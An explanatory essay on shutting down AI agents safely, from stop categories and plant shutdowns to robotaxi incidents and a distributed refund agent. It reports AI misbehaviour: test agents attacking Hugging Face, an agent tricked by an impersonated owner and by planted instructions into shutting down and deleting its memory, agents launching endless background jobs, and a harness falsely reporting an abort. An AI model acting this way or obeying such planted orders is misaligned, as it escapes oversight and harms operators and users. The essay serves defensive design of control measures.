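# Fail-Safe Shutdown of AI Systems and Safe Resumption After a Forced Stop

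## Stopping and restarting an AI system: the basic notions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes has to stop unexpectedly. An operator notices that it is doing damage, an automatic monitor trips, the power fails, or a government orders a company to withdraw a service. Some of what engineers have learned from unplanned stops in other machines also applies to AI. A good emergency stop works even when other things have broken, and it leaves the machine in a state where it can stay without hurting anyone. AI systems also pose difficulties of their own. One system may run on computers owned by several companies, the work it has started may continue after it stops, and whoever wants to restart it has to know whether the cause of the stop is still there.

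Policy debates usually call all this a "kill switch". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of stopping powers from escalators to AI, objects that the phrase suggests a single mechanical act that takes a machine from running to not running. That is roughly right for an escalator, but not for a system that acts through other people's computers, because such a system has several parts that do not stop together.

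### What there is to stop

The core of an AI system is the model, a trained network that turns an input into an output, usually text. A model cannot act by itself. If a user wants an email sent, the model produces a request to send one, and as Perez points out, nothing happens until a program with access to the mail account executes that request. This program, called the harness, is ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs, reads its outputs and carries out the actions they call for. It does so through tools, which are services such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system, and it holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) needed to use them. The model, harness and tools together make an agent. All of it runs on servers, often with the model on one company's and the harness on another's. Some systems also control a machine, such as a car or a pump.

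Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives a similar list. Its example is an agent that files expense claims. Without tools, the model can read the hotel receipt but cannot submit it. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under, such as a rule against submitting a claim without the user's confirmation. The wider sense is the useful one for stopping a system, because the harness is then conventional software that someone can halt, whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

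Stopping one part of an AI system leaves the other parts running. Perez identifies six places where someone can intervene in a running agent. Each has a gap in its coverage, and usually no single party controls all six.

| What someone halts | What can go on regardless | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The harness may still carry out instructions it already has | Model provider |
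| Access to a tool | The harness may retry, or reach the same end through another tool | The company that deploys the agent |
| The harness's server | The harness can start again elsewhere; the model still serves everyone else | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The harness keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| Access to processors | Chips already in use; export controls govern their acquisition, not their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
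| Electrical power | Everything the agent has set going outside; the logs may be lost too | Utility or data centre |

The list is open-ended. Perez adds another place, the channel through which OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages in their July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face.

### Ending a process and ending its effects

Suppose an online shop has an agent process two hundred refund requests overnight. For each one, the model reads the customer's message and the order, then produces an instruction to refund a certain amount. The harness sends the instruction to a payment company, waits for confirmation, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. At the ninetieth request, the night manager sees that the amounts are too high and kills the program.

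Killing the program ends the process but does not reverse the payments already made to eighty-nine customers, some of whom received too much. The harness had sent the ninetieth payment request and was waiting for a response, so the shop does not know whether that payment went through. The other hundred and ten customers have received nothing. If the agent had passed the disputed cases to a second agent, or scheduled a batch of emails for the morning, that work will still go ahead.

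Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes the same problem for agents under test, which may have delegated work, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs independently of them. Stopping the agent can also trigger another program that is set to start when a regular signal from the agent ceases. Lu notes that a shutdown stops only activity still under the control of whoever orders it, and may be unable to undo a change in another organisation's system. According to Perez, no halt reverses completed changes even in the deployer's own databases.

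A message that the work has stopped can also be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which someone pressed Ctrl-C, the usual key combination for interrupting a program, during a thirty-second command. The harness immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but in all three tries the command kept running and finished its side effect, the change it was making outside the agent. The shop's manager would have seen only the abort message. Three tries with one harness in one mode show that this fault can happen, but not how common it is.

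Most stop controls in agent software work only if the software being stopped cooperates. *Airlock* (2026) surveys the controls in widely used agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents, and finds that only killing a process forces a stop. Under A2A, a protocol agents use to hand each other tasks, the operator has to cancel tasks one by one, and the receiving agent attempts each cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages continue after the stop.

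### Four kinds of stop

A planned shutdown happens at a point the designers chose. The refund agent finishes its current case and closes its records, and the harness exits with nothing left unfinished. A pause holds the work where it is and keeps everything needed to continue. It can also be partial. Perez recounts that when OpenAI paused some internal work on its model Astra in August 2026, development of the model continued. A crash results from a fault inside the system, and nobody decides on it. A forced shutdown comes from outside, at a moment the task made no provision for.

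Killing the refund program leaves much the same mess as a crash would, and methods that programmers developed for crashes help clean it up. The normal remedy for a crash is to restart quickly, and many server systems do this automatically. But an automatic restart defeats the purpose of a forced shutdown, because a supervising program brings the refund program back seconds after the manager kills it, and the overpayments continue. Lu therefore wants a shutdown to disable any saved instructions, scheduled tasks and configuration changes that could start the work again. A power cut falls between a crash and a forced shutdown, since it comes from outside the system but involves no judgement about it. An early task after any unexpected halt is therefore to find out whether someone stopped the system deliberately.

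A forced shutdown is not always worth the disruption. If the manager can accept one more overpayment, letting the agent finish request ninety and then pause leaves much less to sort out than killing it partway through. A forced shutdown is appropriate when the agent's next action is itself the danger, or when nobody trusts the agent to obey a request to pause.

### Three ways back

Resuming means continuing the interrupted work from its saved state, so the refund agent picks up at request ninety with its notes. Restarting from a clean state means starting a new run that carries over only what someone has deliberately chosen to keep from the old one. Replacing the system means having something else do the work from then on, such as a corrected model, another program or a clerk.

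Whether to resume, restart clean or use a replacement depends mainly on where the fault lay. Resuming is sensible after a power cut. It is a poor choice if the agent was following a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message, because the saved state probably contains that instruction. A clean restart removes the instruction, provided that the state really is clean. Lu notes that saved instructions, shared memory and altered configurations can outlast a run, and makes a restart conditional on a checked configuration and a review of any such leftovers that the new run will use. If the model itself misjudges refunds, a clean restart will reproduce the error and only a replacement helps. In practice, people often replace one part and keep the rest. For example, when Anthropic restored its model Fable 5 in mid-2026 after a government order had led to its withdrawal, it added a newly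 trained filter against the misuse that had prompted the order.

None of the three deals with effects that are already outside the system. *Airlock* observes that current frameworks recover by returning to a checkpoint (a saved record of the system's state), replaying steps or restoring state. It notes that these methods all run the later steps again and don't contain effects still on their way. In the shop, starting the list from the top could pay eighty-nine people twice.

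### Four settings

What a stop interrupts varies a good deal between kinds of system, and four settings cover most of the ground.

When AI controls a machine, such as a vehicle, a robot or part of a chemical plant, a stop command interrupts motion or a physical process, but momentum, heat and pressure remain after the command. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release that operators wanted to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

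A hosted model service is a model that a company runs on its own servers and customers reach over the internet. Stopping it interrupts every conversation and product that depends on it. A stop can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not sort them by nationality.

Stopping a tool-using agent interrupts a chain of actions, some of them complete, some under way and some not yet begun. Many of those actions take place in systems that belong to someone else, and the person who stops the agent may not be able to see them.

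A training run is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting its numerical parameters step by step. If the run is stopped, it can continue from the most recent checkpoint. The partly trained model has usually not affected anything outside the run. If it was practising with live tools, however, the stop also leaves actions in outside systems unfinished, as stopping an agent does.

The settings overlap. A delivery robot may depend on a hosted model, in which case withdrawing the service could stop the robot in the middle of a street. Legislators have found it hard to cover the whole range with one definition. California's S.B. 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", which covered the training run, the model and every derivative of it under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider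 whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. As Perez observes, the definition did not cover the places where a deployed system acts, so it leaves out most of what went wrong in the refund case.

### From interruptibility to resumption

The scientific consensus that researchers, AI developers and government institutes drew up after meeting in Singapore in May 2026 sets a demanding standard for interruptibility. Human operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Redirecting an agent means changing what it is doing without abandoning the whole task, as when the manager corrects the refund rule and lets the run continue. Learning theorists use "interruptibility" more narrowly, to mean that a system does not learn to avoid interruptions.

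The word "reverse" in that definition is difficult. The Singapore group makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting an agent's effects when necessary. This is feasible for a deleted file with a backup, but generally not for a payment or a message, which can at most be offset by a new action. It seems better to read "reverse" as a duty to clean up after a stop than as an effect of the stop itself.

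*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large populations of interacting agents, covers both stopping agents and restarting them. It calls for authorised overseers to be able to stop single actions and whole agents, with reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated. It also calls for "safe resumption procedures" for cases where analysis concludes that the stop was unwarranted. In addition, it proposes circuit breakers that would automatically slow or halt agents when risk indicators cross a threshold. After a halt, full operation could resume once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

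They state the requirement for resumption but give no procedure. The requirement also matters for stopping, because operators will act on a suspicion if they expect to lose only ten minutes to a mistaken stop, but will wait for proof if they expect to lose a week. Resuming is harder after a justified stop, because someone has to show that the reason for the stop no longer applies.

Existing rules give designers little help with any of this. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can come to a halt "in a safe state" and does not define one, and Perez, who surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Whoever builds the system therefore has to settle five things before the need arises:

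1. Into what state does the stop put the system and whatever it controls?
2. By what means does it reach everything that is running, including work handed to others?
3. What does it save, and is the saved record fit to start from?
4. What does it leave outstanding, and how will anyone find out?
5. On whose decision does the system stop, and on whose does it run again?

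## Safe states: what a stopped system should be left in

A safe state is a condition in which a system, and whatever it controls, can remain without causing harm. A car with its motor off can safely stay in a parking bay for a week, but if it stops in a road tunnel, somebody will eventually drive into it. A condition is therefore safe only in particular surroundings and for a particular length of time. The EU rule that a system must halt "in a safe state" doesn't specify either.

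### What a failure leads to

Designers can often choose what state a system enters when it fails. In a fail-safe design, a failure, including loss of power or signal, puts the system in its safe state. For example, electromagnets lock many office doors. When a fire alarm or a burnt cable cuts the current, the doors unlock so people can leave. A fail-secure design keeps protecting something when it fails. A bank vault stays bolted in a power cut to prevent theft. A clerk could be trapped inside, so the vault also needs a release handle on the inside.

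Software designers face the same choice. If an agent's harness loses its connection to a fraud monitor, it can refuse all payments until the connection returns or let them through unchecked. Refusing is clearly better for refunds, but when a filter that screens calls to an ambulance line fails, it is better to let every call through.

A fail-operational design keeps performing an essential function after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous. For example, an airliner landing automatically in fog uses three separate channels to calculate the same control movements. If one disagrees, the other two outvote it and the landing continues. If the remaining two then disagree, nothing shows which is right, so the system disconnects and the pilots take over. The extra channels give the aircraft time to reach its safe state, which is on the ground.

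### The three stop categories

Engineers who build factory machines classify stops using IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains that the standard's three categories differ in what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, calls this an uncontrolled stop because nothing controls how the parts come to rest. A heavy wheel may keep turning for some time, and the company warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

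If someone cuts all power to a robot arm carrying a sheet of glass by suction, brakes lock the joints, but the suction pump stops and the glass may fall. In a category 1 stop, the arm can slow down and set the glass on a bench before the power is cut. In a category 2 stop, the arm stays still with the glass in mid-air, ready to continue, but only while the power lasts. Its motors are still live, so a fault could set it moving again. This is presumably why *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping a machine when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

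No stop category is best for every machine, and Schneider Electric bases the choice on a risk assessment. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same scheme. The trade magazine Control Design adds that a category 0 stop needs relays that do not hold their last position, and a reset to the initial state afterwards. Relays that hold their position could let the machine start moving as soon as power returns.

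### Why process plants shut down in sequence

A factory machine usually becomes less dangerous as it slows down, but a chemical plant may not. Perez therefore distinguishes between stopping an escalator, which takes one button, and stopping a process plant, which needs a sequenced shutdown.

In some chemical reactors, two liquids react and give off heat. A pump feeds in one of the liquids, a stirrer mixes them, and cooling water carries the heat away. If everything stops at once, the liquid already in the reactor keeps reacting without stirring or cooling. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and the pressure can climb until a relief valve opens or the reactor bursts. Operators therefore stop the feed first, keep stirring and cooling until the heat has died down, release the pressure, and only then turn off the water. Nuclear reactors also need cooling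 after they shut down, because their fuel keeps giving off heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling.

Engineers commonly build plants to trip (shut down automatically) when power is lost, because a power failure gives no warning. If a safety valve needs electricity to close, a broken wire can disable it for months without anyone noticing. Engineers instead use a current to hold the valve open against a spring, so a broken wire closes it and the fault is obvious at once. They choose separately which position each valve takes without power. In a chemical reactor, for example, springs shut the feed valve and open the cooling valve. Anything that has to keep running during the shutdown gets its own supply, such as a water tank on a hill or a battery for the stirrer.

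With this arrangement, every blown fuse stops production, and starting up and shutting down are themselves hazardous. To avoid false trips, plants often use three sensors and trip only when at least two detect a problem. Engineers also make exceptions where a false trip could kill someone. For example, a system that floods a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire should need power to release the gas, because otherwise a blown fuse could release it while people are inside.

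### "When in doubt, switch it off"

The argument for switching off a misbehaving AI system and investigating later depends on three premises: a stopped system does nothing, doing nothing harms nobody, and the act of stopping is harmless. If all three hold, a stop loses at most some work, so even slight doubt about the system is enough to justify it. They very nearly hold for a chatbot that helps with homework. Detailed records from self-driving taxis, which have stopped in public many times, show where they fail.

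A stopped system can still cause harm if it is able to start again on its own. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, with the pedestrian underneath, and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. It stopped for good after 8.8 seconds, because its wheels were slipping against her legs and the slip put the software into a degraded mode. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

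The car moved in order to reach a safe state. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one subsystem detected collisions and selected the response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay put. The subsystem misidentified this impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition, which need not carry the least possible risk. Fail-safe design deals with parts that break, but the investigation found no hardware or software failure in this case, where the software had misjudged the situation.

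The Cruise car was only standing still between two manoeuvres, but a bystander could not have told that from a real stop. A halt protects people only if something prevents the next movement. Cruise later changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed the remote centre's permission to move.

A system that stops and waits can still cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out almost a third of San Francisco. Taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait until they get it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests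 began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 p.m., so answers came late and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes later.

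The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, whereas Waymo counts 829 vehicles in the area between noon and 11 p.m., with 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The agency probably counted stops as cars. Waymo says that over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That would leave about 63, which matches the agency's number of manual retrievals. Waymo also notes that its total includes ordinary traffic delays and that some of the retrieved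 cars were parked out of the way. Even one car stopped in front of a fire engine is enough to make the case against the premise, so the case does not depend on the larger number.

It was reasonable for each car to wait and request confirmation when its software was uncertain about an intersection, since on an ordinary day a worker answers promptly. The blackout left hundreds of cars needing confirmation at the same time, and Waymo admits that it had designed the procedure for its early, smaller deployment. Stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies the internet and technology, observes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars before others. The fleet needed a sequence, as the chemical plant does. Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves.

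Later stops have followed the same pattern. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan because of what the police called a system malfunction. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and says that the suspected failure had triggered safety stops. The police knew of no injuries, but the cars' safety response had put passengers in danger.

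SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes how around a dozen Waymo cars stood in gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 for so long that some ran out of battery, and tow trucks had to remove several of them. The cars were in the position of a machine after a category 2 stop, stationary but powered and ready to continue, and could stay that way only while their batteries lasted.

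Making cars stop more readily does not solve the problem. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, its cars blocked intersections, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water, and the company paused the service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Nobody has shown that the changes made after San Antonio caused the later stops. Still, a car that is more cautious about water is less likely to drive into a flood but will block the road more often.

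The remaining premise, that the act of stopping is harmless, is false even for an escalator. Anyone can press the stop button, but Perez notes that an unwarranted stop can injure riders because it takes effect at once. The coasting machine and the overheating reactor are also counterexamples, as is the Cruise car, because its pull-over was part of how it stopped.

"When in doubt, switch it off" is still a good rule if someone has already checked that the system can safely be halted at any moment and left stopped for as long as an investigation takes. Otherwise, whoever decides whether to stop the system has to compare the likely harm of letting it continue with the likely harm of stopping it and of leaving it stopped. They rarely have time to do that well, so the system's designers should make the comparison in advance.

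### A database migration stopped halfway

The stop categories apply to software fairly well. Suppose an online pharmacy has an agent move a million customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent first makes the website read-only so that no record changes during the copying, which also prevents customers from placing orders. It then creates the new table and starts copying the records in a hundred batches of 10,000. Each batch is a transaction, meaning that the database applies either all of its changes or none. After the last batch, the agent is supposed to switch the website to the new table, allow orders again and delete the old table, but someone stops it in the middle of batch 61.

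| Category | What the stop does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0: remove power at once | Kills the harness and revokes its credentials | 600,000 copied records, an intact old table, a website that takes no orders, and no account of what the agent meant to do next |
| 1: controlled stop, then remove power | Finishes or cancels the batch, reopens the website on the old table, writes down how far the copying got, then kills the harness and revokes its credentials | A working pharmacy, and a partial copy with a label |
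| 2: controlled stop, power kept | Halts the harness between steps but leaves it running and connected | The whole task ready to continue, a website that takes no orders, and credentials that still work |

The category 0 stop leaves the data consistent, because the first sixty batches are complete and the database cancels the unfinished one when the connection drops. But the stop also kills the only program that would have reopened the website, so patients cannot order medicine until a person works out why. The timing of the stop matters too. Killing the agent does no harm before it touches the website, but once it has deleted the old table, there is nothing to go back to if the new one is faulty.

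A category 2 stop also keeps the shop closed, even though it seems gentler. If it happens during a batch, the open transaction may also block other programs that need the same records until the database closes the connection. And if the operator stopped the agent because somebody had taken control of it, the credentials remain usable. The machine builders' rule against using category 2 stops in an emergency applies here as well.

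With software, unlike a robot arm, an operator can freeze the harness with its memory intact and revoke its credentials at the database. The system can then no longer act, but the record of what it was doing survives. This is better for an investigation than killing the harness, but the website remains closed.

The pharmacy could also change the migration itself so that the read-only setting lapses after five minutes unless the harness renews it. The website would use the old table until the final switch, and the pharmacy would keep that table for two weeks afterward. If a hard stop interrupted the copying, the website would start taking orders again from the old table within five minutes, without anyone intervening. Like the spring on the reactor's valve, this design produces the safe state when a signal is lost. However, once the setting lapses, customers may change records that the agent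 has already copied. The final switch must therefore check that the setting never lapsed. If it did, the copying has to start again.

### The dilemma of the controlled stop

Even good design leaves some moments when a hard stop does much more damage than a controlled one. But a controlled stop takes time, and usually the system being stopped has to carry it out, which is a problem if the reason for stopping is that nobody trusts it. To wind down the migration, the agent needs permission to change tables and reopen the pharmacy's website, and the same permissions would let it do serious damage. Its note about how far it got is only as reliable as the agent itself. If the operator kills the agent instead, the website stays closed.

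The dilemma arises only when a hard stop would leave a harmful state and the operator also distrusts the system. If a hard stop is safe, the operator can use one. If the reason for stopping has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, as when a server needs urgent repair, the agent can clean up its unfinished work before it stops.

Machine builders set a time limit on a controlled stop and follow it with a hard stop. ABB's manual for one of its robot controllers, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about one second, even if the braking fails. In its documentation, Schneider Electric describes the controlled phase of such a stop as "not safety-relevant", which suggests that designers should count only on the removal of power at the end.

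For software, the timer has to run outside the system, where the system cannot extend it, and the hard stop must work without any cooperation. Whether to allow a grace period at all depends on three quantities. Let *H* be the cost of cleaning up after a hard stop, *D* the damage that the system could do during the grace period, and *q* the probability that it cooperates and finishes in time. An immediate hard stop costs *H*. A grace period costs nothing if the system cooperates, and *D* + *H* if it does not, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)(*D* + *H*). That is less than *H* when

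*D* / *H* < *q* / (1 − *q*).

Suppose a hard stop would leave the pharmacy with two hours of repairs, while a malicious agent with permission to delete tables could cause eighty more. The ratio is 40, so the grace period is worthwhile only if the operator is more than about 97.6% confident that the agent will cooperate. Few people would be that confident in an agent they had just decided to stop. If the database revokes the delete permission at the moment of the stop, and the worst the agent can then do is add another two hours of repairs, anything above 50% is enough. This calculation is crude because it assumes that a successful wind-down requires no repairs and that an uncooperative agent does its worst, but it shows how strongly the required confidence depends on *D*.

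Shortening the grace period reduces *D* in a machine, because an arm can move only so far in a second. It helps much less with software, because a program can send many commands in a second and a single command can delete a table. Limits on an agent should therefore mainly restrict what it may do during the wind-down, and only secondarily how long it has. Human supervision doesn't solve the problem either, because people can respond too late. Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds, but the car had already started to move.

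If the wind-down fails, the time limit ends in a hard stop, so the state after a hard stop still has to be tolerable. A grace period can make a bad outcome less likely, but it does not make a design safe if sudden loss of power would be disastrous.

The other remedy is for the operator to kill the agent at once and have a separate trusted program carry out the wind-down. This program is small, and engineers write and test it beforehand. Process plants already work this way. The system that shuts the plant down commonly has its own sensors, processor and valves, so a fault in the everyday controls cannot disable it.

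In the pharmacy, the wind-down program would have its own account with a few permissions. It would end the agent's database sessions, mark the new table as incomplete, check that the old one was intact, reopen the website and report to a person. To find out how far the copying had got, it would count records in the database and ignore the agent's notes. The agent would have no access to the program or its account. This design largely removes the need to trust the agent, and it seems the better remedy wherever the task has known steps.

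Many agents, however, do work whose steps aren't known in advance. If the pharmacy's agent had improvised around a problem by creating a temporary table and redirecting a supplier's data into it, the wind-down program would not account for either change. The pharmacy could have the harness block any step that the program cannot undo or safely leave alone, but then the agent could do less. The pharmacy could also use a second AI model to sort out unforeseen states, but that model would need broad permissions too, and the operator would have to decide whether to trust it.

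A trusted program can also be wrong. The subsystem that sent the Cruise car towards the kerb was meant to make things safer after a collision, but it misread the collision. The obvious precaution is to let a wind-down program take only the steps that are safe under every reading of the evidence, and have it wait for a person before taking any others. In the pharmacy, the program could always end the agent's sessions, but it would not reopen the website if the old table looked damaged. This precaution works only if the person answers. Waymo's cars also waited for people, and during the blackout far more cars were requesting help than there were staff to respond. An operator who runs a thousand agents should expect one fault to stop many of them at once, and should have enough staff, or few enough agents, to handle it.

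## The stop function: reaching everything that is running

A well-designed safe state is of little use if the order to stop doesn't reach everything that is running. The stop function is engineers' name for the whole chain from the first sign of trouble to a confirmed halt. It includes whoever or whatever raises the alarm, the person or program that decides, the route the order travels, the equipment that carries it out, and the check that everything has stopped. The chain can fail because people don't act. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston in February 2026 and became trapped in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders went past him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

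Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. Two language models sorted the incidents, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

### What the mechanism has to do

The stop function has to operate outside the agent's reasoning and beyond the reach of its permissions. A stop order sent to the model is just another text input, and the agent may misread it, follow a conflicting instruction or be unable to obey. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had email accounts, a chat server and wide control over their own virtual machines. Under pressure from one researcher, an agent named Ash announced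 more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it kept replying whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to filter messages or halt its own processing.

The agents could also edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. A stop rule in one of those files would have lasted only until the agent changed it or somebody talked the agent into changing it. Like the pharmacy's wind-down program, the stop function therefore needs its own account, preferably on a machine the agent cannot alter.

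The stop must also take precedence over the system's other work. Suppose the online shop's refund program checks for a stop message only when it finishes with a customer. If the payment company takes four minutes to answer, the stop is delayed by four minutes too, and if stop messages join the same queue as refund requests, the stop is held up behind a hundred and ten customers. Retries can also conflict with the stop, because the harness may treat a blocked payment as a temporary network fault and keep trying, perhaps through the shop's backup payment service. The stop has to override all of this activity, but it must not override other protections, such as a reactor's cooling water, because shutting those off would cause harm.

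A stop order can't reach an agent whose connection has failed, so losing the connection must also stop the agent. Programmers can arrange this by giving the agent a key that, like the pharmacy's read-only setting, lapses unless it is renewed. A control service renews the key, and the time left on it limits how long an unreachable agent can continue. An agent that takes six actions a minute can take 30 more on a key with five minutes left, but 8,640 on a key with a day left. However, when keys are short-lived, a breakdown of the renewal service stops every agent, including healthy ones. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the same principle to single actions. An action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it explicitly confirms it, so a missing response from any control blocks the action.

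A stop must stay in force until a person deliberately lifts it. Supervising programs that automatically restart crashed software can undo it. An operator typically sets how many copies of a program should run, and the supervisor starts a new one whenever there are fewer, perhaps on a different machine that nobody is watching. The operator therefore has to set that number to zero and withdraw the program's credentials so that any copy that still starts can do nothing.

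Agents can also resume on a schedule. OpenClaw, the software in the study by Shapira and colleagues, activates each agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, and can run other tasks at set times. Ending the current conversation might stop such an agent for only half an hour. Lifting the stop and starting the system should be separate steps. On a factory machine, releasing the emergency button only permits a restart, and someone still has to press start.

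Finally, the mechanism has to check that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. Another of Shapira and colleagues' cases shows the danger of leaving this check to the agent. A researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for other people's private information, and Ash refused to cooperate any further. The researcher then changed their chat display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash checked the permanent user number behind the name and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner.

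According to the summary of the case, Ash then complied with an order to shut down the system, though the screenshot's caption describes it only as beginning to prepare a shutdown. Ash also deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user number into the agent's instructions, but note that this remedy depends on the platform. It seems better to ensure that no message to the agent can shut it down, so that a stranger gains nothing by sending one. The order should go to the separate stop mechanism, which can require a cryptographic key. This would also protect against forged orders from other agents. In another case, an outsider planted instructions in a document that Ash treated as its rules, and Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down.

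Strict authentication can also slow down the people who ought to be stopping the system. A night manager who has to find a security key and wake a colleague loses time. But a shop can't offer everyone on the internet a stop button, like the one on an escalator, without giving attackers an easy way to close it. One sensible arrangement would let any member of staff on duty pause an agent, require two people to shut down a whole service, and let outsiders report trouble without proving who they are. Outsiders may report a problem before the operator knows about it. In the July 2026 attack, Perez notes, Hugging Face ended the break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were responsible.

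### Stopping a distributed agent, step by step

After several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody intended or sanctioned, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting the agent's network access and its communication with the servers that run the model. The agency also tells them not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework.

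*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies, counts external data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of an agentic system, along with the model and its tools. Suppose the parts of the shop's refund system are spread over several companies. Three copies of the harness run on rented servers, and a supervising program replaces any copy that stops running. The model runs at its provider, and a second agent, on another firm's software, handles disputed cases. The night manager orders a stop at 2 a.m., when a batch of emails is scheduled to go out at 7 a.m.

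The stop program first withdraws the agent's credentials and network access, because this affects every copy at once, including copies that nobody has found, whereas killing a program requires knowing where it is. Changing a password is not enough, since a program that has already logged in may stay logged in. The NCSC advises organisations to include keys, access grants and authenticated sessions when assessing the damage an agent could do. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity. If the refund agent shares a payment key with the shop's checkout, revoking that key stops customers from buying anything. The shop also has to block the harness's access to tools, because cutting the link to the model does not cancel instructions that the harness already has.

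The program then holds the queues and scheduled jobs. Otherwise, a separate mailing service would send the email batch at seven, even with the refund agent stopped. Holding the batch is better than deleting it, since someone will later need to see what it contained and may want to send part of it. Finding all the jobs is harder. When a researcher in the Shapira study asked Ash to keep watch on a file, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!" Another agent scheduled a job that would check for messages indefinitely. An operator could not have relied on either agent to list its unfinished work. The infrastructure should therefore record every process and schedule as the agent creates it, and keep them all inside one enclosure that the operator can close.

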